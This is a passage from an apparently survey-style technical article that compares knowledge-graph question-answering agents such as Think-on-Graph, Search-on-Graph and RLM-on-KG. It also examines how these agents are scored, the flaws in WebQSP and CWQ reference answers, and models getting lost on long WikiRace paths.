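The system can also stop early. In the first round, if a relation from an example is available, the software tries the whole example path at once. For the *Jaws* question, a solved question about another director's birthplace would lead it to follow "directed by" and "place of birth" to Cincinnati. The model then decides whether the result answers the question. Xu and colleagues report that the system tried this shortcut on 1,407 WebQSP questions and got an early correct answer to 864 of them, about 53 per cent of the whole test set. On CWQ, it tried the shortcut on 89.2 per cent of questions,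 but got an early correct answer to 26.0 per cent of those.

These figures leave out how many questions the shortcut ended early with a wrong answer. They also leave out the total number of model calls saved, which matters because the feature is meant to reduce cost. The approach also needs solved questions about the same graph. WebQSP and CWQ come with thousands, but a company that has just built a graph of its own products may have none.

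### Leaving the search to the model

Search-on-Graph removes most of the program surrounding the model. Sun and colleagues give the model their lookup tool, five worked examples, and an instruction to keep making calls until it reaches an answer. The method has no fixed number of hops and no separate scoring or planning step. The search ends when the model writes an answer instead of another tool call.

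Sun and colleagues give the example question "What is the capital of Vincent van Gogh's birth country?" From Van Gogh, the model follows "place of birth" to Zundert, "contained by" to the Netherlands, and "capital" to Amsterdam. Out of context, "contained by" isn't an obvious match for a question about capitals, but the model can tell that it has reached a town and needs a country. Think-on-Graph's prompt for scoring relations contains the question, the current entity and the list of relations, but not the path that led there. Sun and colleagues argue that this omission makes a fixed search more likely to drop a relation that is necessary but doesn't resemble the question.

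They compared the two methods on six question sets. The two QALD sets use Wikidata, and the others use Freebase. The table also includes the original Think-on-Graph results with GPT-4:

| Question set | GPT-4o, no graph | Think-on-Graph, GPT-4o | Think-on-Graph, GPT-4 (original) | Search-on-Graph, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 34.3% | 57.2% | 66.7% | 84.8% |
| WebQSP | 68.4% | 80.2% | 82.6% | 91.3% |
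| CWQ | 51.7% | 48.9% | 67.6% or 69.5% | 75.1% |
| GrailQA | 35.3% | 65.5% | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| QALD-9 | 66.7% | 58.9% | – | 79.4% |
| QALD-10 | 45.3% | 45.2% | 53.8% | 74.4% |

(The original paper gives two figures for GPT-4 on CWQ because its tables swap the results of Think-on-Graph and ToG-R.)

Search-on-Graph scores highest on every dataset, but the GPT-4o version of Think-on-Graph looks like a weak baseline. It did worse than GPT-4o with no graph on CWQ and QALD-9, and no better on QALD-10. The Search-on-Graph paper attributes this to GPT-4o being worse than GPT-4 at complex reasoning, but I don't think that can be the whole explanation.

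ChatGPT, an older model, scored 37.6 per cent on CWQ without a graph but 57 to 59 per cent with Think-on-Graph in the original paper. Prompts written for older models may have worked poorly with GPT-4o. Against the original GPT-4 results, Search-on-Graph's lead on CWQ shrinks from 26 points to between 6 and 8.

Its lead over Plan-on-Graph is smaller still. With GPT-4, Plan-on-Graph scored 87.3 per cent on WebQSP and 75.0 per cent on CWQ. All these scores come from models that are well out of date, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for judging current agents. The comparison suggests that a single model with one tool can do about as well as a system with separate steps for planning, memory and reflection, which is a good reason to prefer the simpler design.

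Search-on-Graph makes fewer model calls than Think-on-Graph, which also made it faster on WebQSP, where it took 16 seconds per question compared with 31. On CWQ, Search-on-Graph was slower because of its long prompts, taking 77 seconds per question compared with 55.5.

Giving the model control of the search makes the choice of model more important. On CWQ, Search-on-Graph scored 56.1 per cent with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters, 70.0 per cent with one of 30 billion and 77.1 per cent with one of 235 billion. Versions trained to reason at length also did better than ordinary ones, especially on multi-hop questions. Unlike Think-on-Graph, the loop has no built-in limit on computation, so a developer who wants one has to add it, as Sun and Kazakov did by allowing at most five turns.

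### When a cheap rule is enough

A model that chooses its own route may do better than a fixed search and still not be worth the money. *RLM-on-KG* (Volpini and Raad, 2026) compared a model against simple rules on the same graph. Volpini and Raad both work for WordLift, which sells knowledge-graph software.

Their graph is simpler than Freebase. It divides five well-known novels, including *Moby-Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*, into short passages and links each passage to the people, places and organisations it mentions. Two entities are neighbours if they appear in the same passage. The links have no relation names, so the model has to choose where to go without being told how the entities are related.

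Volpini and Raad measured whether each method found the right passages for 519 questions. They did not test the final answers. Their measure was F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of retrieved passages that are relevant) and recall *R* (the share of relevant passages that the method retrieves):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

| Method | F1 | Approximate cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Find passages similar to the question | 38.4% | 2,000 tokens, under 1 second |
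| Do the same, then expand by one hop | 45.4% | 2,000 tokens, under 1 second |
| Follow fixed rules for up to three hops | 43.3% | 5,000 tokens, 5 seconds |
| Let Gemini 2.0 Flash choose | 45.8% | 50,000 tokens, 2 to 5 minutes |

The model beat the multi-hop rules by a statistically significant margin of about 2.5 points. Its advantage over the one-hop rule was negligible, although it used about 25 times as many tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, did better in a separate run, scoring 47.2 per cent, compared with 44.8 per cent for the one-hop rule and 42.8 per cent for the multi-hop rules. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model running locally, failed to finish 53 of 100 questions and did no better than the rules.

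Volpini and Raad conclude that using the model to choose the next step is worthwhile when the evidence is scattered and the model is good at using tools. Their results support the point about tools fairly well, at least among the models they tried, but the evidence on scatter is less consistent. Gemini's advantage over the multi-hop rules was 1.85 points when the relevant material was in one to five passages, 3.21 for six to ten, and 2.42 for eleven or more.

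Two examples show how exploring further can help or hurt. For a question with 13 relevant passages, the rules stopped after two hops with an F1 of 0.348, while the model continued for 12 turns and reached 0.609. For another question, with ten relevant passages, the rules scored 0.800, while the model again took 12 turns, explored minor characters and scored 0.400. In the second case, the evidence was close to the starting point, and the extra exploration only added irrelevant passages.

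To try to keep the model from revisiting nodes and searching indefinitely, the software adds a summary to the prompt after every turn. The summary lists the passages collected, the entities already explored and the known entities still to explore. The software also removes duplicate calls. The rule-based search has a stronger safeguard, because its code skips any entity it has already visited. Volpini and Raad don't report a test without the summary, so it is hard to tell how much it helps.

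The model can end the search by writing a final response. The software ends it if the turn budget runs out, or if four turns in a row add no new passages and at least half the budget is gone. This lets the model stop early without relying on it to detect when it is stuck.

The results have important limits. Volpini and Raad ran each full test only once, and in earlier tests on 50 questions, the same configuration's score had varied by about two points between runs. They also used the same text-similarity program to identify the correct passages and to rank the retrieved ones. Both Claude and Gemini did worse than the one-hop rule on MuSiQue, a set of questions with only about 20 passages each. Volpini and Raad suggest, but haven't tested, trying the one-hop rule first, which takes less compute, and calling the model only when the evidence seems scattered.

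### A correct plan from outside

The planners above can fail because the model writes a bad plan or explores it badly. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) removed the first problem in an experiment. It tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions over Wikidata. In one condition, the models received all the supplied facts at once. In another, they received them hop by hop, according to a correct plan that they had not written.

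The hop-by-hop version scored 0.057 lower on F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A bad plan can't explain the drop. Canedo suggests that the models lost sight of the question as a whole.

The models in this experiment didn't choose what to look up, so it didn't test navigation. It also relied on a set of facts small enough to fit in a prompt, which an agent on a large graph doesn't have. Still, it counts against designs in which an outside planner gives a model one step at a time and hides the rest. Search-on-Graph avoids this by keeping its full history in view. But Canedo cites work by Shan and Luo in which a limited history of the path did better than a complete one, so a full history may not always be best.

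### What more freedom buys

The methods differ in which decisions they leave to the model:

| Method | Choosing where to go | Going back | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | Model scores relations and entities | No | Model's check or the depth limit |
| Plan-on-Graph | Model chooses, guided by its plan | Model can name earlier entities | Model's check after each round |
| Exemplar-Guided Planning | Model chooses, and software adds relations from examples | Model can name earlier entities | Model's check, sometimes in the first round |
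| Search-on-Graph | Model chooses | Model can query an earlier entity again | Model alone |
| RLM-on-KG | Model chooses among tools and entities | Model can, but the prompt discourages it | Model, lack of progress or the turn budget |

The freedom to choose relations has the clearest benefit. Replacing the model with a text-similarity program lowered Think-on-Graph's score by seven to ten points, while choosing entities at random barely lowered it on the same questions. The benefit of being able to revise a plan is harder to isolate. Plan-on-Graph scored 79.7 per cent on WebQSP in Xu and colleagues' run with GPT-3.5, compared with 76.2 per cent for Think-on-Graph in its original paper. On CWQ, the difference was between one and three points. These modest gains come from separate experiments and reflect the combined effect of the plan, the memory and the backtracking.

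Letting the model decide when to stop can save a lot of calls on easy questions, but it makes the number of calls on a hard question difficult to predict. A fixed search has a known maximum number of calls, but it may stop one hop short of the answer. RLM-on-KG's mixed stopping rule seems a sensible compromise because the model can finish whenever it has enough information, while the code limits how long it can continue without progress.

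The same division makes sense for the rest of the search. A capable model is worth using to choose relations, particularly if it is given the path that led to the current entity. Ordinary code can track visited nodes and enforce the budget with less computation, and it will do so even when the model doesn't follow a reminder in its prompt.

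## How success is scored

Most tests of graph agents score only the final answer, not the route the agent took. A program compares the answer with a reference answer, and the same answer can get full marks under one scoring rule and zero under another.

### One answer, three scores

One CWQ question asks, in garbled English, for the musical genres of the person who wrote the song "Please Say You Will". In a trace that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the agent follows the "lyricist" relation from the song to Scott Joplin, then the "genre" relation from Joplin to Ragtime and March, which together form the reference answer.

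Hit@1 awards a point if the agent's top answer, or its only one, is in the reference set. Exact match awards a point only if the agent's text is identical to the reference text, usually after software has removed capitals, punctuation and articles. If the rule covers the whole list, one missing genre costs the point. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision and recall, as it did for passages in the RLM-on-KG experiment. For answers, if *A* is the reference set and *B* is the agent's set, precision and recall are

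*P* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|,  *R* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|.

| Agent's answer | Hit@1 | Exact match, whole list | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragtime, March | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Ragtime | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Ragtime, March, Blues | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Blues, Ragtime | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ragtime music | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Hit@1, the usual score on WebQSP and CWQ, does not penalize incomplete lists, so an agent that finds only one of a director's 20 films gets full marks. Score names also mean different things in different papers. Chen and colleagues use exact match as the test for a hit, while Sun and Kazakov report it as a separate score. Under the word-overlap F1 that Canedo uses, the answer "Janis Joplin" could get half marks when the reference is "Scott Joplin", even though they are different people.

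The last row of the table shows the main weakness of comparing text. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from WebQSP, where the question is what the Australian dollar is called, and exact match accepts "AUD" but rejects "Australian dollar".

Containment, a looser rule than exact match, accepts any response that includes the reference text. One of Sun and Kazakov's training runs scored 36.45 per cent on containment but zero on exact match, because none of its 3,531 responses followed the required format. The zero therefore reflected the model's formatting rather than its knowledge. But containment can also accept wrong answers, such as "definitely not March" when the reference text is "March".

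Zhang and colleagues instead ask GPT-4o-mini whether two answers mean the same thing, but only when exact match fails. On their own question set, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 47.4 to 57.0 per cent. The judge never removes points, so any mistakes it makes can only inflate the score.

### What the agent gets for free

The usual tests make navigation easier than it would be for a real user's question, because they often supply the topic entity, as Chen and colleagues do. A user who asks what George Wilson does for a living gives only a name, which could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, another in *Dennis the Menace* or any of several athletes. The agent would have to choose one before taking its first hop.

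Tests also often use a reduced graph. Sun and Kazakov use a portion of Freebase prepared for RoG, an earlier question-answering system. It has 8.3 million triples, well under 1 per cent of the number Chah counted in the full download. They found that 99.5 per cent of CWQ questions could be solved within two hops in this portion, so missing facts are unlikely to explain their agents' low scores. However, the agents never had to search the whole of Freebase.

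The test questions also normally have an answer in the graph, because they are built from queries. CWQ's questions, for example, began as queries over Freebase that software turned into English and paid workers rephrased. An agent gets no credit for correctly reporting that a fact is missing. Under Hit@1, "I couldn't find it" and a wrong guess both score zero, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. This would be a poor incentive in a company's own graph, where gaps are common and a false answer may be expensive.

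### Checking the reference answers

Zhang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 datasets. Two annotators with experience in the field reviewed each one independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 52 per cent of 100 WebQSP answers and 49.33 per cent of 300 CWQ answers to be correct. Sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way for WebQSP and six for CWQ, but even the top of either range would be a poor accuracy rate for a standard test.

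Their examples show several different problems:

| Problem | Question | Reference answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" | 2005 | It is a year |
| Outdated answer | "Who is the president of Peru now?" | Ollanta Humala | He left office in 2016 |
| Incomplete answer | Which heraldic supporters are on the British coat of arms? | Lion | The unicorn is missing |
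| Ambiguous question | "What was the book written by Charles Darwin?" | 153 entries, 94 of them distinct | He wrote many books |
| No factual answer | "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" | Not given | It asks for suggestions |

All of these come from WebQSP except the coat of arms, which comes from GraphQuestions, another set built on Freebase.

The audit itself contains minor errors. It gives the accuracy of MetaQA, a set of film questions, as 20 per cent in one place and 25 per cent in another. It also reports 98.67 per cent for a sample of 60, which no whole number of correct answers can produce. These errors don't affect the WebQSP and CWQ figures.

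An honest agent could score above 52 per cent, because Zhang and colleagues count outdated answers as errors even though the test can mark them correct. For example, an agent that looks up Peru's president in a graph frozen years ago should find an old name, and the test will accept it. Their table doesn't separate outdated answers from the other problems, so we can't tell how often this happens.

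Chen and colleagues' trained agent scored 86.1 per cent on WebQSP, far above 52 per cent. If the audited sample is representative, about 34 of those points must come from questions whose reference answers the annotators rejected. The agent may have matched some of these answers by faithfully reporting old facts, and others by following habits it picked up from similar training questions.

Outdated reference answers also favor agents that read Freebase over models that answer from memory. A model that correctly names Peru's current president loses a point that an agent would get by repeating the old name in Freebase. The graph therefore looks more useful than it is for questions about the present.

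### A cleaner set of questions

To produce better questions, Zhang and colleagues built KGQAGen-10k from Wikidata. They began with 16,000 entities from a list of important Wikipedia topics and used the following procedure for each:

1. The software retrieves about 15 neighbours of the starting entity, such as the Nobel Prize.
2. GPT-4.1 decides whether these facts support a clear question that needs at least two hops. If they don't, it picks entities to explore, preferring a specific one such as Alfred Nobel to a general one such as Norway, and the software adds their neighbours.
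3. Once there are enough facts, GPT-4.1 writes a question, its answers, the facts that support them and a SPARQL query.
4. The software runs the query on Wikidata and keeps the question if the results match the written answers. If they don't, GPT-4o-mini gets up to three attempts to repair the query before the software discards the question.

This produced 15,451 questions, of which 10,787 passed the final check. The researchers then reviewed 300 by hand and judged 289 correct, or 96.3 per cent. They were checking their own work, so an outside audit would be more convincing. One advantage of the method over fixed labels is that anyone can rerun the stored queries when Wikidata changes and find out which answers are out of date.

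The query check only shows that an answer agrees with Wikidata. It can't detect an error in Wikidata, or a question whose English wording doesn't match its query. The questions also cover subjects unevenly, with 42.3 per cent on the arts and 17.3 per cent on astronomy.

### Do the rankings change?

If bad labels affected every model equally, they would distort the scores but leave the ranking alone. Sun and Kazakov tested this with eight untrained variants of Qwen, a family of open models. They ranked the models by exact match on CWQ and on KGQAGen-10k, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

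ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the eight models was 0.976. It is calculated as ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. With no ties, a correlation of 0.976 means the rankings differ only in the order of one pair of neighbouring models, since Σ*d*² is then 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/504.

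This is reassuring for a rough comparison of untrained Qwen models, but it provides little evidence about trained agents, as Sun and Kazakov acknowledge. A trained agent can do much better on one question set than on another.

RoG outscored Think-on-Graph on WebQSP but fell well behind it on KGQAGen-10k. RoG uses a version of LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023, trained to propose chains of relations. In the published results that Chen and colleagues collected, it scored 85.7 per cent on WebQSP, and Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 scored 82.6. On KGQAGen-10k, Zhang and colleagues report Hit@1 of 21.3 per cent for RoG and 52.6 per cent for Think-on-Graph with GPT-4o. Think-on-Graph used a different model in each test, but that seems unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

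### Scores with no graph at all

An agent's score is hard to interpret unless you know how the same model scores from memory. The Search-on-Graph comparison showed that GPT-4o can answer about half of the questions in CWQ and two-thirds of those in WebQSP without a graph. Zhang and colleagues found that it answered 90.39 per cent from memory on FreeBaseQA, a set of trivia questions with unusually accurate labels, so an agent could score very well there even if it navigated badly.

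KGQAGen-10k questions are harder to answer from memory, but models can still answer some of them that way. The table gives accuracy on the 1,079 test questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging any answer that failed exact match. The last column gives accuracy when the model received the facts behind each question and didn't have to find them.

| Model | No graph | With a graph method | Given the supporting facts |
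|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 12.3% | 27.3% (RoG) | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 51.4% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 59.9% (Think-on-Graph), 60.2% (Plan-on-Graph) | 84.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | – | – |

GPT-4.1 was instructed to write questions that could not be answered from general knowledge, but it still scored 57.0 per cent on them without a graph. All these models are now old, and newer ones may have memorised more.

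Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph raised GPT-4o's score by only about six points, while giving it the supporting facts raised it by more than 30. Even LLaMA2-7B scored higher when given those facts than GPT-4o when it had to search for them. Finding the facts was therefore a much bigger problem than reading them, at least with these methods.

A trained agent itself needs to be tested with and without tools, because training can change what a model recalls as well as how it searches. Sun and Kazakov's best 7-billion-parameter agent answered 38.4 per cent of a sample of 200 CWQ questions with tools and 26.4 per cent without them, so it could achieve most of its score without the tools. Testing whether the agent used the graph for a particular answer requires a different design.

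### When an agent runs out of steps

An agent may spend its whole budget without submitting an answer. Under best-effort scoring, the software then asks it for a final guess and counts that guess if it is right. Chen and colleagues also use a stricter rule, finish-or-fail, which counts an answer only if the agent has made at least one tool call and submits properly within its budget. Here the budget was eight hops. They ran three agents based on Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from each set:

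| Agent | CWQ, best-effort | CWQ, finish-or-fail | WebQSP, best-effort | WebQSP, finish-or-fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 39.2% | 14.4% | 63.1% | 35.3% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 56.8% | 51.5% | 66.8% | 64.0% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 74.0% | 86.1% | 80.2% |

Under the stricter rule, the trained model, which had learned from solutions converted from SPARQL, lost 4.4 points on CWQ. The untrained model lost 24.8 points, nearly two-thirds of its score. The untrained model usually failed to complete the task, but its best-effort result alone might suggest that it could navigate about half as well as the trained model.

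Chen and colleagues present finish-or-fail as a way to distinguish answers based on evidence from those based on memory or luck. It removes last-minute guesses, but an agent can still make one irrelevant call and then submit an answer from memory.

The rule also penalises a model that finds the evidence but does not submit an answer. On questions whose reference route has two hops, the untrained model submitted an answer only about a third of the time. When it did, it was right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 85.6 per cent for the trained model, though the questions the untrained model answered may have been the easier ones.

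The size of the budget can even change which agent scores higher. In a separate test on CWQ with a limit of one hop, Plan-on-Graph scored 36.9 per cent and an agent trained only on CWQ scored 4.3. With three hops, the trained agent scored 58.3 and Plan-on-Graph 48.3. Chen and colleagues also varied the total number of actions, including looking up names and submitting. The trained agent scored zero with four actions, 47.4 per cent with eight and 73.7 per cent with 13, and allowing more than 13 made no difference. A finish-or-fail score therefore means little unless the budget is reported with it.

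### Longer questions or different questions?

Researchers often group questions by hop count to test whether longer paths are harder. If they combine several datasets to get enough questions of each length, they may be comparing the datasets instead. Canedo found this problem in his own experiment on 125 Wikidata questions, where all the one- and two-hop questions came from LC-QuAD 2.0 and all the longer ones came from QALD-10.

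| | LC-QuAD 2.0 | QALD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hops | 1 or 2 | 3 or more |
| Questions | 82 | 43 |
| Average number of reference answers | 3.12 | 7.70 |
| Answer present in the supplied facts | 76 of 82 | 16 of 43 |
| F1 with the graph | 0.710 | 0.270 |
| F1 without the graph | 0.231 | 0.427 |

The drop from 0.710 to 0.270 may have causes other than an inability to follow long paths. The QALD questions had more answers to find, and in 27 of the 43 cases the facts given to the models didn't include the answer. The same six models also did better on QALD than on LC-QuAD when they had no graph, so the longer questions were not harder in every respect.

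Comparing the last two rows with each other is also misleading, because the models had to use only the supplied facts when they had the graph but could answer from memory when they didn't. Canedo concluded that graph facts hurt performance at three and four hops, then retracted the finding when he realised that the instructions had changed along with the facts.

Comparing questions of different lengths within one dataset, as Chen and colleagues do with CWQ, largely avoids the problem, though other properties of the questions may still vary with length. Hop counts from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers count different things. In the Giza question, Egypt is one hop from the pyramids, but the reference route has three hops because it includes checking the connection to Mubarak. This difference in counting may be why Sun and Kazakov describe nearly all of CWQ as solvable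 within two hops, while about six in ten reference routes in Chen and colleagues' sample have three or more.

### Which scores can be compared

The safest comparisons use the same questions, reference answers, scoring rule and budget. Chen and colleagues' finish-or-fail result for CWQ meets these conditions. Their trained agent scored 74.0 per cent and Plan-on-Graph scored 51.5, with the same underlying model. With 1,000 questions, chance can't plausibly explain a 22.5-point gap. The trained agent therefore appears to be better at this task, although it had trained on similar questions and Plan-on-Graph had not.

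That 74.0 is much less comparable with the 75.0 per cent that Plan-on-Graph scored with GPT-4 in its original paper, which used a different model, a different selection of questions and best-effort scoring.

Two agents' scores may not be directly comparable even when they share a base model and a dataset. Sun and Kazakov's best 7-billion-parameter agent scored 40.0 per cent on CWQ, while GraphWalker scored 79.6 with the same base model. But GraphWalker also learned from about 21,000 example walks and used a keyword search and a second model to rank the results. The complete systems perform very differently, but the gap doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the tools.

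To measure the value of the graph, the same model has to answer the same questions with and without it. The instructions should also be the same, including whether the model may use its memory. Outdated reference answers need to be corrected first, or their questions removed, because they favour whichever setup reads the old graph. Corrected answers also matter for claims about real-world accuracy, because a score of 80 per cent on WebQSP measures agreement with its labels, many of which are wrong.

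## Getting lost on long paths

Most questions in WebQSP and CWQ need only a few hops. On longer paths, even a careful agent has many chances to go wrong, a problem known as compounding error. If an agent chooses the right link 95 per cent of the time, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the search, its chance of completing a path of *n* hops is 0.95ⁿ. That is 90 per cent for two hops, 66 per cent for eight and 21 per cent for 30.

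The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can go back. A mistake might then cost only two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. An agent with ten steps for an eight-hop path can afford one mistake, and if it is also 95 per cent accurate when undoing mistakes, its chance of success is

0.95⁸ + (8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹) ≈ 0.92.

The first term is the chance of a perfect run, and the second is the chance that the agent makes one mistake, in the first eight steps, and takes nine correct steps. Two spare steps recover most of the loss, but only if the agent notices its mistake.

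Mistakes also tend to cluster on the same questions. At one extreme, an agent might get every step right on 95 per cent of questions and every step wrong on the rest. Its accuracy per step would still be 95 per cent, but it would complete 95 per cent of eight-hop paths. Backtracking or retrying won't help with the other 5 per cent if the same false belief causes the error each time.

### Racing through Wikipedia

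In the game WikiRace, a player starts at one Wikipedia page and tries to reach another by clicking links. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to test language models. Wikipedia's links have no relation names, so they form a looser kind of knowledge graph than Freebase, and the model has to guess from a page's title where it might lead.

The test uses 549,232 pages from June 2025, all reachable from one another. At each step, the model sees the current page's title, the target, a list of the pages it has visited and at most 50 links, but not the article's text. It then picks one link. It has 30 steps to reach the target. The length of the shortest route determines the game's difficulty.

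| Model | Easy: 3–4 hops, 200 games | Medium: 5–6 hops, 150 games | Hard: 7–8 hops, 100 games | Average extra steps in solved hard games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 95.0% | 66.0% | 23.0% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5% | 56.0% | 18.0% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 16.0% | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7.0% | 5.1 |
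| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 9.3% | 0.0% | – |

On the hard games, GPT-5 and the two Claude models are only three games apart, too close to rank. The ICML 2026 conference abstract of *LLM-WikiRace* still gives 29 per cent as the best score. Newer models have since overtaken all the leading models in the table, so the table reflects the first half of 2026 and may well understate what current models can do.

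Models rarely take the shortest route even when they succeed, as the last column shows. When Opus 4.6 solved a hard game, it took about ten more steps than necessary. In early tests with Llama 3.3 70B, raising the step limit helped at first because the model could recover from bad choices, but the benefit levelled off before the limit reached 30.

Gemini 3.1's score falls from 96 per cent on the easy games to 29 per cent on the hard ones. If every hop carried the same risk, it would score about 92 per cent on the hard games, so the individual choices must be harder too. One likely reason is that pages seven or eight clicks away tend to be obscure. The targets in the published examples include small villages in India and Croatia, and a model may know little about which pages link to them.

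The hard games have no human score. On a set of public WikiRace games easier than the easy level, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 won every game and people won 98.5 per cent. People took on average at least one more unnecessary step than the models, but they had to choose from all the links on each page.

The 50-link limit helps the models. About 71 per cent of pages have fewer than 50 links, but on the others the software keeps the 50 closest to the target. It shuffles them and doesn't reveal the distances, but it has already removed many of the worst choices.

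To see how much this mattered, Ziomek and colleagues reran some models with links chosen at random. GPT-5 Mini's score barely changed on the easy and medium games and fell from 11 to 7 per cent on the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 53 to 33 per cent on medium games and from 10 to 3 per cent on hard ones. Most open models scored about the same as before.

However, the "random" lists always included the best link, so the shortest route remained available at every step. An agent on a real knowledge graph has no such guarantee, because the fact it needs may be missing or hidden by a limit on results. The published comparison also leaves out the strongest models.

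### Knowing the links and planning a route

A model can lose at WikiRace because it doesn't know how subjects are connected or because it plans badly. To separate these causes, Ziomek and colleagues gave models 1,000 pairs of pages and asked whether the first page linked directly to the second. It did in 200 pairs. In another 600, the pages were two, three or four hops apart, and in the last 200, only the second page linked to the first.

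Among ordinary chat models, those that scored higher on this quiz also won more WikiRace games. Models trained to reason at length had win rates up to 20 percentage points higher than expected from their quiz scores. Ziomek and colleagues call this difference the planning gap and suggest that reasoning training makes models better at using what they know.

That seems plausible, but the models compared differ in more than their reasoning training. The quiz also tests whether a model can recognise a link between two named pages, while the game requires it to think of pages that might lead to the target. One reasoning model, GPT-5 Mini, showed no gap.

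A game with the Croatian village of Sječevac as its target shows how knowledge and planning interact. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 both started at Vielsalm and went to the page for Belgium. Gemini 3 then chose Croatia and reached the village three clicks later. Opus 4.5 mistakenly placed Sječevac in Serbia and spent most of the next 12 steps among Serbian towns. It eventually reached the page for Croatia but clicked back to Serbia.

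### Going round in circles

Opus 4.5's first mistake in that game was choosing a poor link. An agent can also stay lost because it doesn't notice that it has stopped making progress, or because it notices but can't find another route.

In one game, Gemini 3 reached the page for the Parthenon and chose Athens as a route to the British Museum. Six steps later it was back at the Parthenon and chose Athens again for much the same reasons, without detecting the repetition. At step 26 it detected the repetition, chose Ephesus instead and won.

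In a game whose target was the Indian village of Rojhuwas, Opus 4.5 reached a page with only two links, "Berry" and "Beri", and "Beri" led back to the same page. It wrote that it seemed to be in a loop but chose "Beri" again because a page about fruit looked even less promising. Gemini 3 also lost this game, after spending most of steps 8 to 30 moving between the nearby towns of Bawal and Rewari.

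Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5, with three wins and three losses at each level. Gemini 3 revisited a page in 66 per cent of these games and Opus 4.5 in 61 per cent. Because the sample was chosen to have equal numbers of wins and losses, these figures don't measure how often the models loop in general. In nearly every case, the model mentioned the repetition in its reasoning, which suggests that the models failed to recover from loops more often than they failed to notice them.

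Across all 100 hard games, Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86 per cent and won only 10 per cent of those, while it won every game without a revisit. Opus 4.5 revisited a page in 92 per cent. Ziomek and colleagues give its success rate after a revisit as 1 per cent in one place and 12 per cent in another, but only the higher figure is compatible with its 18 wins. Gemini 3 recovered much more often on the easy games, where it revisited a page 13 per cent of the time and won 62 per cent of those games.

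Models that looped more often also won less often, but the definition of a loop partly explains this. A losing game lasts all 30 steps, so it offers more chances to revisit a page than one won in ten. Returning to a well-connected page to try a different link also counts as a loop, although that is often what a lost agent should do. Repeating the same choice from the same page would be a better sign that an agent is stuck.

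Models also search too narrowly in tasks without a graph. *Failing to Explore* (2026) includes HillSearch, a game in which a model has a limited number of queries to find the highest point. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed, it had often settled on a lower peak early and spent most of its remaining queries nearby. Across all the study's tasks, simple programs that balanced trying new places against returning to good ones did better than the models.

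### Mazes and graphs with meaningless labels

World knowledge can help or mislead a model on Wikipedia, but it doesn't help in a random maze. The GraphWalk mazes had walls in half their cells and routes of at least 15 steps. An agent that was 95 per cent accurate at each step and could not recover from mistakes would complete a 15-step route only 46 per cent of the time, but Ghandi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 with tools solved all ten mazes.

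Unlike a model playing WikiRace, it had the straight-line distances to the goal, it could go back, and the software marked the cells it had visited. Other models also solved more mazes when they could explore with tools. GPT-4.1 mini went from none to all ten, GPT-4o mini from none to eight, and the larger GPT-4o from one to six. With only ten mazes, the difference between six and eight means little. Without tools, the models' routes often jumped between cells that weren't adjacent or went through walls.

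On the artificial graphs, which are closer to ordinary knowledge graphs, five models without special reasoning training answered 120 questions each. With the whole graph in the prompt, they got 72 of the 600 answers right, and with tools they got 130. Most of the gain came from questions that didn't require a long search:

| Question type | Correct with tools, of 50 | Correct with the whole graph in the prompt, of 50 |
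|---|---|---|
| Find nodes with a given property | 47 | 18 |
| Find nodes joined by a link whose property is not a given value | 27 | 9 |
| Find nodes within a set number of hops of a given node | 27 | 24 |
| Give a property of a node at least two hops away | 14 | 10 |
| List all paths through a given type of node | 1 | 1 |
| List paths of varying length | 0 | 0 |

The first two question types account for 47 of the 58 extra correct answers. On the four types that require following paths, tools raised the number of correct answers only from 35 to 42 out of 200. This supports step-by-step exploration less strongly than the maze results do. The two hardest types also require long lists of paths, so the results there don't show whether the models got lost or couldn't write out a complete answer.

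The reasoning model o4-mini gave 59 correct answers, more than any of these five models, but o3-mini gave only 27. Neither had the tools, so it isn't clear how much exploration would have helped them.

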